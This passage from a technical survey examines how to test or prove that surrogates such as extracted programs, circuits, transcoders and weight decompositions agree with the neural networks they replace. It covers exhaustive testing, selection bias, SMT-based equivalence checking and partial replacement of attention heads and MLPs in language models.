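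$$6 + 6^2 + \dots + 6^7 = 335{,}922$$

possible inputs. They checked every one on another network with the same design and found 42 errors, all on lists in which some value occurred six or seven times. That is about one error in 8,000 inputs. If they had drawn 3,000 inputs at random from this domain instead, they would have had a 69% chance of finding no errors.

Lee and colleagues then added more lists with high counts to the training data and retrained the network from five random starts. All five networks answered all 335,922 inputs correctly. This check was run on the networks after the networks had settled on discrete options, not on the extracted Python. The conversion to Python should preserve the answers, but a developer planning to deploy the Python could run the same check on it directly.

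An exhaustive check gives the exact number of errors, so it needs no confidence level or assumption about which inputs are common. Developers can check fidelity the same way, by running the source network and the surrogate on every input and comparing the outputs, provided that neither chooses its outputs at random. If both are correct on the whole domain, they must agree there. The check doesn't cover inputs outside the domain, such as a list of eight values, which could still produce an error.

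The number of possible inputs limits exhaustive testing. With six symbols, there are 279,936 lists of length seven but 3.7 quadrillion of length 20, and testing all the lists of length 20 would take more than a century at a million per second. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, testing every three-token sequence at that speed would take about four years, and testing every four-token sequence would take about 200,000 years.

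When there are few enough inputs, though, testing them all can be more practical than using an SMT solver. On a harder counting task, the solver took about 100 minutes to check all lists of six values and hadn't finished with lists of seven after eight hours. Lee and colleagues then ran the program on every list of seven and found no errors.

### Why the same test can't choose a surrogate and vouch for it

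Lee and colleagues had less success with sorting. Networks trained in the ordinary way failed on 4 to 20 of the 19,530 possible inputs. After about 30 exploratory attempts at retraining, they had one network with no errors. This is weak evidence for the training method, since the other attempts failed. But they checked every input, so the network is correct on the whole domain even though they picked it from about 30 attempts.

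A clean random test would be much weaker evidence if the developer had tested many networks and kept one that passed. A network that is wrong on 11 of the 19,530 inputs, the average for ordinary training, has an 18% chance of passing 3,000 random tests, so five or six of 30 such networks would be expected to pass. Any one of these would have passed by luck and would still be wrong on 11 inputs.

If developers decide on $m$ candidates before the test, they can correct for this by dividing the allowed 5% chance of error among them. The limit for a candidate with a clean test then rises from $3/n$ to

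$$\frac{\ln(m/0.05)}{n}.$$

For 100 candidates and 3,000 tests, the correction raises the bound from 0.1% to 0.25%, a modest increase. It no longer works if developers use the results to design the next candidate. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that a test set gives a valid estimate only for a model that doesn't depend on it. If a developer finds a disagreement, patches the surrogate and runs the same test again, the surrogate now depends on the test. It may pass because of the patch and still fail on similar inputs.

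The same problem affects the extraction methods. D-RASP extraction tries many programs and selects the shortest one that reaches the 90% threshold. That program has probably benefited from chance, so its true match rate could be slightly below 90%. Measuring the match rate on a new sample would correct for this.

Public rankings of language models show how large the effect can be. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies privately tested many versions of a model on a ranking called Arena and published only the best result. In a simulation, this practice let a family of models with a lower average score rank above one with a higher average.

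A simple remedy is to choose on one set of tests and measure on another. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) does this by splitting the tasks in several benchmarks. It notes that ranking on half the tasks inflates the winner's score about 1.4 times as much as ranking on all of them, because smaller samples vary more. The other half is still needed for an unbiased score.

Dwork and colleagues developed a way to reuse a test set safely. If a model's training and test scores are close, developers learn only that they are close. If not, they get the test score with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. The method can handle a huge number of models as long as few of them draw on the budget, but the amount of data it needs grows with the square of the precision required. To estimate a rate to within 0.1 percentage points, its guarantee requires billions of test inputs, compared with 3,000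 for a single clean test on new data.

For rare disagreements, a fresh sample is therefore usually the better choice. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies this rule to AI agents that propose changes to themselves. Its method freezes each proposed version before collecting its test data, and divides the allowed chance of error among all the versions. Developers of a surrogate can do the same with little effort while they keep the source network running, because they can compare the two on every new input.

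## What can a formal proof of agreement cover?

A formal proof can cover every possible input, even when the inputs are real numbers, such as sensor readings, or when there are too many strings to check one by one. This is possible because the proof is based on the formulas that define the source network and the surrogate, rather than on running them. So far, researchers have produced proofs of agreement mainly for small networks, and often only for small regions around known inputs.

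### Agreement as a question for a solver

An SMT solver can search a declared domain for an input on which the source network and the surrogate differ. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) sets out the procedure for two networks, and it is much the same when one of them is a program:

1. Write the source network as equations that link an input $x$ to its output.
2. Write the surrogate as equations in the same $x$.
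3. Add the constraints that $x$ is in the declared domain and that the two outputs differ.
4. Ask the solver for values that satisfy everything. If it finds some, $x$ is a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the two agree on the whole domain.

Verification tools work best with networks that use the function $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which consists of two straight lines. Suppose the source network is $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1)$, the surrogate is $g(x) = x$, and the declared domain is all numbers from 0 to 1. The first ReLU then just returns $x$, which leaves two cases:

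- If $x < 1$, the second ReLU returns 0, so $f(x) = x$. The outputs can't differ.
- If $x \ge 1$, then $f(x) = x - (x-1) = 1$. The domain allows only $x = 1$, where $g(x)$ is also 1.

Neither case contains a counterexample, so the network and the surrogate agree on all of the infinitely many numbers in the domain. If we extend the domain to 2, the second case contains counterexamples such as $x = 1.5$, where the network returns 1 and the surrogate returns 1.5.

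Each additional ReLU can double the number of cases, so two networks with 50 ReLUs each could have $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Solvers rule out many cases at once, but no known algorithm is fast on every problem. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that checking whether the outputs of two ReLU networks always stay within a given distance is coNP-complete. A counterexample is therefore quick to confirm, but proving that none exists is as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient method. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proves the same for checking whether two networks always make the same decision. Transformers are harder to encode because attention multiplies variables together and softmax uses exponentials.

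Proving agreement on a smaller set of inputs is easier but less useful. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) considers replacing an image classifier with a smaller, faster one. It first requires the two to agree on every possible image, including meaningless noise. It then gives a more practical requirement, that they agree on slightly brighter or darker versions of a fixed set of images.

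### Networks that are nearly copies

Most work on proving that two networks agree compares a network with a compressed or retrained version of itself. The obvious method, subtracting one network's output range from the other's, loses too much information. If two identical networks each have outputs between 0 and 1, this method allows any difference from −1 to 1, even though the true difference is always 0. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through such an example, in which tracking the difference itself from layer to layer gives exactly 0.

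To see how this works, let $h$ and $h'$ be the vectors that enter a layer in the two networks, and $W$ and $W'$ the layer's weights. Then

$$Wh - W'h' = W(h - h') + (W - W')h'.$$

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference that this layer's weights create. For example, suppose both networks receive the same number between 0 and 1. One multiplies it by 2 and the other by 1.9. Subtracting their output ranges, 0 to 2 and 0 to 1.9, gives a difference between −1.9 and 2, while the formula gives a difference between 0 and 0.1.

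Teuber and colleagues built a tool called VeryDiff on this principle. It has to approximate the ReLUs, so its bounds still widen as it goes through the network. If they become too wide for a proof, it splits the domain in half and tries each half separately. The researchers compared it with α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, on whether two networks' outputs stay within a set distance:

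| Networks | VeryDiff: proofs | VeryDiff: counterexamples | α,β-CROWN: proofs | α,β-CROWN: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 150 | 153 | 121 | 150 |
| Handwritten digits | 352 | 62 | 175 | 110 |

The collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. For the digits, the domains were small changes to particular images.

Close outputs can still lead to different decisions when two options are nearly tied. Tracking the difference didn't help VeryDiff prove that decisions always match. Teuber and colleagues say such a proof is typically impossible over a large domain, because removing weights from a network always changes some of its decisions. Most of the extracted programs described so far would have the same problem. If a program matches its network on 90% of inputs, a solver can only confirm that they differ.

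They therefore require the decisions to match only where the source network is confident. If softmax gives the chosen option a probability of at least $\delta$, its logit must lead every other logit by at least

$$\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

When the source network is at least 90% confident, its top logit leads every other by at least 2.2. Its decision must match the replacement's when this lead is more than twice the largest difference between their corresponding logits, so it is enough to prove that no logit differs by as much as 1.1. VeryDiff proved 77 such claims about networks that classify particle collisions for the Large Hadron Collider, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN. But some of the proofs apply only at 99.99999% confidence or above, which is a very weak guarantee. Even with a lower threshold, the proof doesn't cover inputs on which the source network is less confident, where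 mistakes are more likely.

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, object that a single bad input, however rare, makes a strict proof fail. Such a proof also can't distinguish a compressed network whose outputs differ too much on 0.5% of inputs from one whose outputs differ too much on 10%. They instead prove that the outputs are close on at least a given share of a region. Their bounds are tighter than earlier ones but can still be very loose. In one of their examples, an earlier method guarantees closeness on at least 13.9% of inputs and theirs on at least 23.6%, but the same figures imply that the share is at least 77.8%. These shares also depend on the distribution assumed within the region, which may differ from the distribution of inputs in use.

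Tracking differences helps only when the two networks have similar weights. A distilled student that starts from random weights usually ends up with quite different weights from the source network, and a Python program has no layers to pair with the network's. Circuits are better suited to this comparison because they keep the source network's weights.

### Circuits that come with a proof

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to find circuits in image classifiers. They copy the network, fix everything outside the circuit in the copy to constant values, and join the copy to the original so that both receive the same input. A verifier can then treat the pair as one network and check how far apart their outputs can get.

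They call a circuit input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the network's throughout small regions around a set of images $x_1, \dots, x_k$:

$$\|f_C(z) - f(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of some } x_j.$$

Here $f$ is the network and $f_C$ is the circuit with its constants. This property matters most for replacement, because a circuit with fixed constants can run without the rest of the network.

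A circuit is patching-robust if its output hardly depends on what replaces the parts of the network left out of it. To test this, Hadad and colleagues give the circuit a fixed image $x_j$ while the original network processes another image $z$ and supplies the missing activations. The circuit's output must stay within $\delta$ of the network's output on $x_j$ for every $z$ in a region. This addresses the problem that a circuit's score can change with the kind of ablation, at least for activations that inputs in the region can produce.

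To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and try removing one component at a time. They keep a removal only if the verifier can still prove the property. They compared this with the same search using sampled inputs in place of proofs, and ran each search on 100 batches of images. For input robustness, the averages were:

| Images | Sampled circuits that were robust | Time (sampling) | Time (proof) | Components (sampling) | Components (proof) |
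|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 | 6.8 |

All the circuits from the proof-based search were robust because the search rejects any removal it can't prove safe. They were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed the patching robustness test, compared with all of those found with proofs.

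Removing one component at a time doesn't always give the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that should output $x_2$. One component computes $x_2$, and two others both compute $x_1$ and cancel each other out. Removing only one of those two changes the output, so the search would keep both, although it could safely remove them together. They prove that this can't happen if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They can guarantee that property when they certify both kinds of robustness together and any combination of activations from different inputs could also occur on a single input. Real networks may not meet the second requirement, because all their activations depend on the same input.

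They also calculate a lower limit on circuit size by looking for small groups of components that the network can't do without. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each group, so it can't be smaller than the smallest set that does. Some of their circuits were exactly that size, so under the same assumptions no smaller circuit would have worked.

These proofs cover infinitely many images, but all are close to an image in the batch. A circuit could pass verification and still behave quite differently from the network on a new photo. The networks are also small, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. Researchers have verified a circuit in a network about the size of GPT-2, but it covers only one narrow behaviour, the handling of quotation marks.

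### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Understanding how a network works can make it possible to prove something about its behavior on all inputs without running it on each one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this with 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP, and on average they are right on 99.92% of lists.

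The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The rest of the network contributes little, but the proof still has to account for it. Gross and colleagues therefore use a worst-case version of ablation, replacing the unexplained parts with whatever values would do the most damage instead of zeros or averages. If the network would still give the right answer with those values, its answer with the real values must be right too.

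Their proofs give a lower limit on accuracy, which is a claim about the specification. But Python's `max` function always meets that specification, so the same number is a lower limit on how often the network agrees with `max`. They tried 102 kinds of proof, and these three show the trade-off between cost and strength:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | $2^{47}$ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
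| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Also bound parts of the network separately | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof works because attention takes a weighted average. For the list 5, 9, 30, 12, the network has to output 30 despite the influence of 5 and 9. A mixture of 5 and 9 can't interfere more than the worse of the two would alone, so the proof only needs to check lists that contain 30, end in 12 and use at most one other number.

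The third proof saves more time by finding the worst case for each part separately, but those worst cases may not be able to happen together. Suppose one part adds $y$ to a score and another subtracts $y$, where $y$ is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but adding the separate minimums gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average effect of one part into the other before finding the worst cases. Without this step, the guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

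On lists of four numbers, sampling gives a stronger result than the two faster proofs. Testing 3,000 random lists would typically show, with 95% confidence, that accuracy is at least about 99.7%. A proof's lower bound, however, is certain. The faster proofs also work on longer lists, when there are too many possible lists to check them all. For lists of 20 numbers, running every list would take about $2^{148}$ operations, while the second proof guarantees 88.4% accuracy on average in under two minutes.

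### Why small unexplained errors ruin the guarantee

The attention scores in these transformers come from multiplying several matrices. The product has one direction about 620 times stronger than the next, so replacing the product with that direction alone changes little. To save computation, Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying. They then had to allow for an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

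The same problem gets worse with depth. Suppose each layer adds an unexplained error of at most $e$ and can multiply the errors from earlier layers by up to $L$. After $n$ layers, the worst case is

$$e(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}) = e\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1}.$$

If each layer adds an error of up to 0.001 and can triple the error it receives, the bound after ten layers is 29.5, which could easily exceed the top logit's lead. Real errors usually point in different directions and partly cancel, so the actual total may be tiny. But a proof can use this cancellation only if someone can show why it happens, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation.

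Two later studies extended the method to networks with a ReLU layer. One of them, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), studied a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. The researchers found that its MLP approximates the area under a curve, with each of its 512 neurons contributing one rectangle. The exact area is known, so they could bound the MLP's error from the widths of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve, without trying all 3,481 pairs of numbers. The bounds were between 48% and 70% of the typical size of the correct value, while the real errors were 3% to 5%. Part of the gap arises because crowded rectangles in one place make up for sparse ones nearby, an effect the researchers couldn't calculate efficiently.

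Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their proof is close to what a replacement would need. They build an idealised version of the network from their explanation, calculate how far its correct logit leads the others, and bound how much the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones. If the lead is large enough relative to that bound, both networks must give the right answer. This method guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and took a third of the time needed to try every input. But there are only 14,400 inputs, so a developer could try them all. For now, proofs like this are more useful for testing an explanation than for certifying a replacement.

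### Estimates that give up strict proof

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, is developing such estimates. Its *Competing with sampling* explains that random sampling is extremely slow at measuring the chance of a rare catastrophe, and that understanding a network's structure could make this faster. In principle, the same approach could estimate how often a surrogate disagrees with its source network.

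Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output from its weights without running any inputs. They start with a known input distribution and work out how each layer changes the distribution's mean, spread and finer details of shape. For instance, if the input to a ReLU follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the ReLU's average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4. The method keeps the most important of these statistics and drops the rest, rather than assuming their worst-case values.

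On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, this method beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greater for rarer events. The researchers also used it to distil one random network into another of a different width, so it can already estimate a simple measure of the difference between two networks.

All these networks had random weights. Training creates structure that the estimate may miss, and the result is then not guaranteed to be close. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes a trained network with only 432 parameters and says that even matching the accuracy of sampling on it would be "a major research breakthrough". The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that training frontier models with such estimates is a long way off.

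### What a valid proof leaves out

A proof of agreement applies only to the declared domain. The surrogate $g(x) = x$ matches its network exactly from 0 to 1, but at 100 the network returns 1 and the surrogate returns 100. Developers who rely on the proof therefore need to check that each input is in the domain. This check is easy when the domain is a range of numbers or a maximum input length, but much harder when it is something like "ordinary photographs".

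Proofs usually treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. Different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order, so the same network can give slightly different logits on two machines. Gross and colleagues treat rounding as a separate part of their proof, while the proofs about rearrangements leave it out. If the top logit has a clear lead, developers can add a bound on the rounding error to the other errors and still prove that the decisions match, but this may fail when the top logits are nearly tied.

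The solver also works from equations that someone has written, and these may not match the software that runs. The equations might use an old version of the weights or omit a step that rescales the input. If a mistake produces a false counterexample, developers will notice when they run the real network on it. A mistake that hides counterexamples is more dangerous. For example, if someone accidentally defines the domain as numbers above 1 and below 0, no input satisfies the constraints, and the solver will correctly report that no counterexample exists for any surrogate. Developers can catch some of these mistakes by putting a deliberate error into the surrogate and checking that the solver finds it.

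Finally, the proof may establish the wrong property. Teuber and colleagues found networks whose outputs were provably close but whose decisions sometimes differed. Even an algorithm proved to agree exactly with the source network would repeat the network's mistakes, such as the email classifier's acceptance of "25.net".

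## Can extracted programs replace parts of a working network?

Nobody has extracted a program that could replace a whole language model, let alone proved that one matches the original. Developers can instead replace one part of a network at a time and keep the rest, as Tan and colleagues did when they replaced a few MLPs with formulas. Programs can also replace some attention heads in working language models with a moderate loss in performance. Showing that the network relies on an installed program is harder, because other parts of the network can often do the same job.

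### Python programs for attention heads

Hayes and colleagues replace only the part of an attention head that computes its attention weights. Their programs take the text of a sentence and return a table of these weights, while the head's own matrices still determine what it copies.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the programs. For each head, the procedure was:

1. Run the source network on short, simple stories and record the head's attention weights.
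2. Give the language model a summary of the strongest 2.5% of these weights, and ask for a Python function that predicts the pattern on new sentences. The function can call standard software for analysing grammar.
3. Score the function, show the language model where it did best and worst, and ask for one revision.
4. Keep whichever version scores higher on sentences held back for this purpose.

The score is called intersection over union (IoU). If $A_{ij}$ is the real weight that position $i$ puts on position $j$, and $\hat{A}_{ij}$ is the program's prediction, then

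$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}.$$

Suppose a head puts 70%, 20% and 10% of its attention on three tokens, and the program puts all of it on the first. The score is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. A score of 60% means the program misplaces a quarter of the attention.

The researchers produced 1,664 programs, one for every head in four models, for about $150. They tested each model's programs on all of that model's heads. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 small and 99.9% in TinyLlama-1.1B, the best fit was a program written for a different head. The programs therefore seem to capture common attention patterns better than the peculiarities of individual heads. With the best program for each head, the average score was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B.

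BERT, the only one of the four models whose heads can attend to later words as well as earlier ones, was the hardest to fit. In GPT-2, heads in early layers were generally harder to fit than those in later layers. In Llama-3B, the poorly fitted heads were scattered throughout the network. No model was fully covered, and a substantial share of heads scored below 60%.

### What replacing a quarter of the heads costs

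Hayes and colleagues then ran the models with programs in place of the real attention weights, starting with the best-scoring heads. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity on the stories by as little as 16% on average across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B. These were the easiest heads to replace, so replacing a random 25% would probably raise perplexity more. Programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced.

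A fairer comparison is with deleting the same heads. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deleting heads did more damage than replacing them with programs at every level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. The researchers suspect that many of the best-fitted heads are attention sinks, which mostly attend to the first token and contribute little. A program can imitate such a head very well, but deleting the head would also have little effect on the model.

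The same problem affects the results for question answering. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, programs could replace 30–40% of the models' heads without a significant drop in accuracy. But deleting the heads gave almost the same accuracy, up to about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's. For these two models, the stable scores are therefore weak evidence that the programs reproduced what the heads do. Each benchmark also had only 200 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points for a score near 50%.

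A model with some parts replaced by programs could also keep the same score while getting different questions right. The study doesn't report how often the altered models chose the same next token as the originals.

### Circuits that were almost exact

A much stricter standard is exact agreement on every input in a declared domain. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, pursued this for two small tasks. In one, a language model must close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. In the other, it must choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. Only the logits of the two candidate tokens count, so a circuit can pass even if it ranks a third token above both.

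An ordinary GPT-2 is hard to translate into equations for a solver. Somani therefore used a modified source network, training a model of the same size with simpler attention and activation functions and then removing its layer normalisation by fine-tuning. Removing the normalisation raised the loss by only 0.0087, and all the changes together raised it by 0.0716 compared with a GPT-2 trained in the same way.

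The search for circuits went through three rounds. Each round ended with a single test on fresh prompts, which then joined the development set for the next round:

| Development prompts | Fresh prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The first bracket circuit was right on every development prompt but failed on nine fresh ones. The last one was right on all 512, but only because it had grown to 340 connections and included all 144 attention heads, so it was hardly simplified. The last quote circuit had 17 connections and missed one prompt. Even the perfect scores on 256 fresh prompts are compatible with an error rate of about 1.2%.

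Both tasks need the same simple algorithm, which finds the opening mark and copies its type. The difference in circuit size must therefore come from how widely the network spreads the computation, and a developer can't predict circuit size from the difficulty of the task. An earlier pilot had also seemed to give exact circuits, but its 128 prompts were 16 templates, each repeated eight times.

### Retraining that routes around the program

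Somani then installed programs in two attention heads of the quote circuit. As in the work on Python programs, each program determines which positions its head attends to, and learned weights determine what the head copies from them. Installing a program can disturb the network, and the obvious remedy is to retrain it until it behaves as before.

In a test model with about 8,000 weights, retraining restored the original behaviour almost perfectly, with a KL divergence of 0.0000074 in one run. But the retrained network did not depend on the programs. When the training objective penalised this, the computation shifted to a different attention head. The network depended on the programs only after a stricter objective and another round that replaced the new head as well.

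The same approach failed on the larger model. After retraining, the network eventually answered all 1,280 prompts from the last round correctly, so it would have scored perfectly on an agreement test. But removing both programs changed none of those answers, so the programs made no difference to its decisions.

The network could mostly bypass the two heads before any retraining. In the network without programs, switching off the heads still left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct (98.1%). With the programs installed but no retraining, the network made 23 errors, all on the 24 prompts it had got wrong with the heads off. The programs had therefore corrected only one answer. Retraining corrected the other 23 without making the network depend on the programs.

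### Freezing the rest of the network

The solution was to freeze every weight except those that carry the programs' output into the rest of the network. Let $f_\theta$ be the network with trainable weights $\theta$, and $f_\theta^{-}$ the same network with the program heads switched off. If training starts from $\theta_0$, then

$$f_\theta^{-}(x) = f_{\theta_0}^{-}(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

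This holds because the trainable weights can affect the output only through the program heads. With those heads switched off, the network is the same as it was before training, so training can't have created a new route that bypasses them. The old backup route still produces the right answer on 1,256 prompts.

Training only two numbers, one to scale each program's output, was enough to get all 1,280 answers right. Somani kept a version with more trainable weights because its perplexity on ordinary text was slightly lower, at 25.57. The network's perplexity was 24.67 before the programs were inserted.

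One of the two programs then proved unnecessary. The final circuit has three connections, which run from the token vectors to the first MLP, from there to the remaining program head, and from that head to the logits. Somani verified four properties of this circuit on the 1,280 prompts:

- It always chooses the correct quotation mark.
- Changing irrelevant content never changes its choice.
- Every connection is necessary. Without any one of them, the circuit changes its answer on 640 prompts.
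- Its choice stays the same if each number in the final vector changes by up to 0.01.

Running the circuit on every prompt would be enough to check the correctness of its choices, but the last property covers infinitely many vectors. Each candidate's logit comes from multiplying the final vector by a fixed vector, $u_1$ for the correct mark and $u_2$ for the other. If each number in the final vector changes by at most $\epsilon$, the gap between the two logits can shrink by at most $\epsilon\,\|u_1-u_2\|_1$, where the last factor is the sum of the absolute differences between $u_1$ and $u_2$. The choice is therefore safe if

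$$\epsilon < \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\|u_1-u_2\|_1},$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two logits. On the least secure of the 1,280 prompts, this limit is about 0.015.

The full set of checks took 67 seconds. For a given prompt, the program always selects the same positions, and each unit in the MLP stays on a known side of the bend in its activation function. The circuit then reduces to arithmetic with exact fractions, so the solver doesn't need to search.

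### What the verified circuit leaves open

Somani sums up the lesson as "we must build the object we can verify". The proof applies to a newly built object, so it doesn't show that the original attention head followed the program's rule, or that the unmodified network had a three-connection circuit for the task. The proof also compares the circuit with a rule for correct answers, so it addresses whether the circuit meets a specification rather than whether it is faithful to the source network.

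All 1,280 prompts were used to build the circuit, so none were left to test it on unseen prompts. Somani records a counterexample from outside the declared domain, a very short artificial input. The proof also covers the circuit with the rest of the network switched off. In use, the rest would run too, and the evidence that the complete network chooses the right mark on these prompts comes from running it, not from the proof. The bracket task has no verified circuit at this scale.

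This result is still useful if a component only needs to work on a fixed, known list of inputs. But few uses of a language model have such a list. The GPT-2-sized network also needed several modifications before the proof could cover a choice between two punctuation marks.

### A program that matched every example

Developers can compare a program with an existing circuit without modifying the network. Somani tried this on circuits from language models that other researchers had trained to have mostly zero weights. A small ReLU network first learns to imitate the circuit on a limited domain, and an SMT solver then looks for an input on which the program and the small network differ. The result applies to the circuit only if the small network matches it throughout that domain, which requires a separate check.

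A program for counting brackets passed the solver's check. The program for quotation marks had agreed with its circuit on 100% of the dataset, but the solver found a counterexample, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. The circuit closed the quotation with a single mark and the program closed it with a double one. The program therefore doesn't fully match the circuit, although its answer looks correct. Somani searched only a restricted family of programs, so one outside that family might still match the circuit.

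### Replacing every MLP with learned features

Some replacements consist of learned features instead of readable code. A transcoder is a network trained to produce an MLP's output from its input using a large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers can often connect a feature with a recognisable pattern in the text, which is much harder with the MLP's own neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. The replacement for the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

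$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{k \to \ell}\, a_k,$$

where $a_k$ holds the feature activations at layer $k$, and $W_{k \to \ell}$ determines what they add at layer $\ell$.

"Circuit Tracing" replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer language model with learned features and kept the original attention heads. With 10 million features, the altered model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. Agreement could be higher on ordinary text, where the original is often more confident, but the test didn't measure whether the altered model reproduces the original's mistakes.

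Agreement is low partly because errors build up. The features were trained on vectors from the original model, but later layers in the altered model receive vectors that earlier replacements have changed. Image models have a similar problem. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that performance stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer at every position.

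Agreement can be much higher on a narrow set of prompts. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter language model chose the same next token as the model 98.7% of the time, on 50 prompts for each stage of the task. The paper concludes from this that a poor replacement can't be why it found no circuit for one kind of memory operation in that model. That conclusion is too strong, because a replacement can choose the same token without reproducing the mechanism behind it.

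*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes between how well a transcoder reproduces an MLP's output and how well the whole model works when transcoders replace its MLPs. A developer who wants to run the altered model needs the second measurement because it includes the effects of accumulated errors.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid these errors when they study a single prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each transcoder's output and the real one, and add it back. They also fix the attention weights at their original values. The result matches the original exactly on that prompt, but only because of these corrections. It can't process a new prompt unless the original model processes it first, so it can help explain the original but can't replace it.

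Altering features to test the explanation had similar effects on this corrected model and the original one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Two models can therefore produce identical outputs on a prompt and still respond differently to the same internal change.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up the weights themselves. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

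$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top,$$

where each piece measures how much of the direction $v_c$ is present in its input and writes that amount in the direction $u_c$. A separate network predicts which pieces matter at each token. The researchers train the pieces so that the remaining ones can be switched off, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output much.

They applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It ended up with about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token. These are the losses on new text with different pieces switched on:

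| Pieces switched on | Loss | Share of original training needed to reach that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Those that matter, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The model with all its pieces is nearly the same as the original network. Keeping only the pieces predicted to matter raises its perplexity by about 26%, and it then predicts text no better than the original network did after 12% of its training.

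Switching on random amounts of the pieces that seem unnecessary for an input does little harm, but a deliberate search can find combinations that change the output drastically. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of such a search, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their method with transcoders by replacing only the MLPs. Their method had a lower loss for the same number of active parts when each method used its standard training objective. This advantage disappeared when the objectives were the same, although their method did better when the test differed from the training. As with the corrected transcoder model, using theirs as a surrogate still requires running the original first, because the network that predicts which pieces matter takes the original's internal activations as input.

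### Why good reconstruction is not enough

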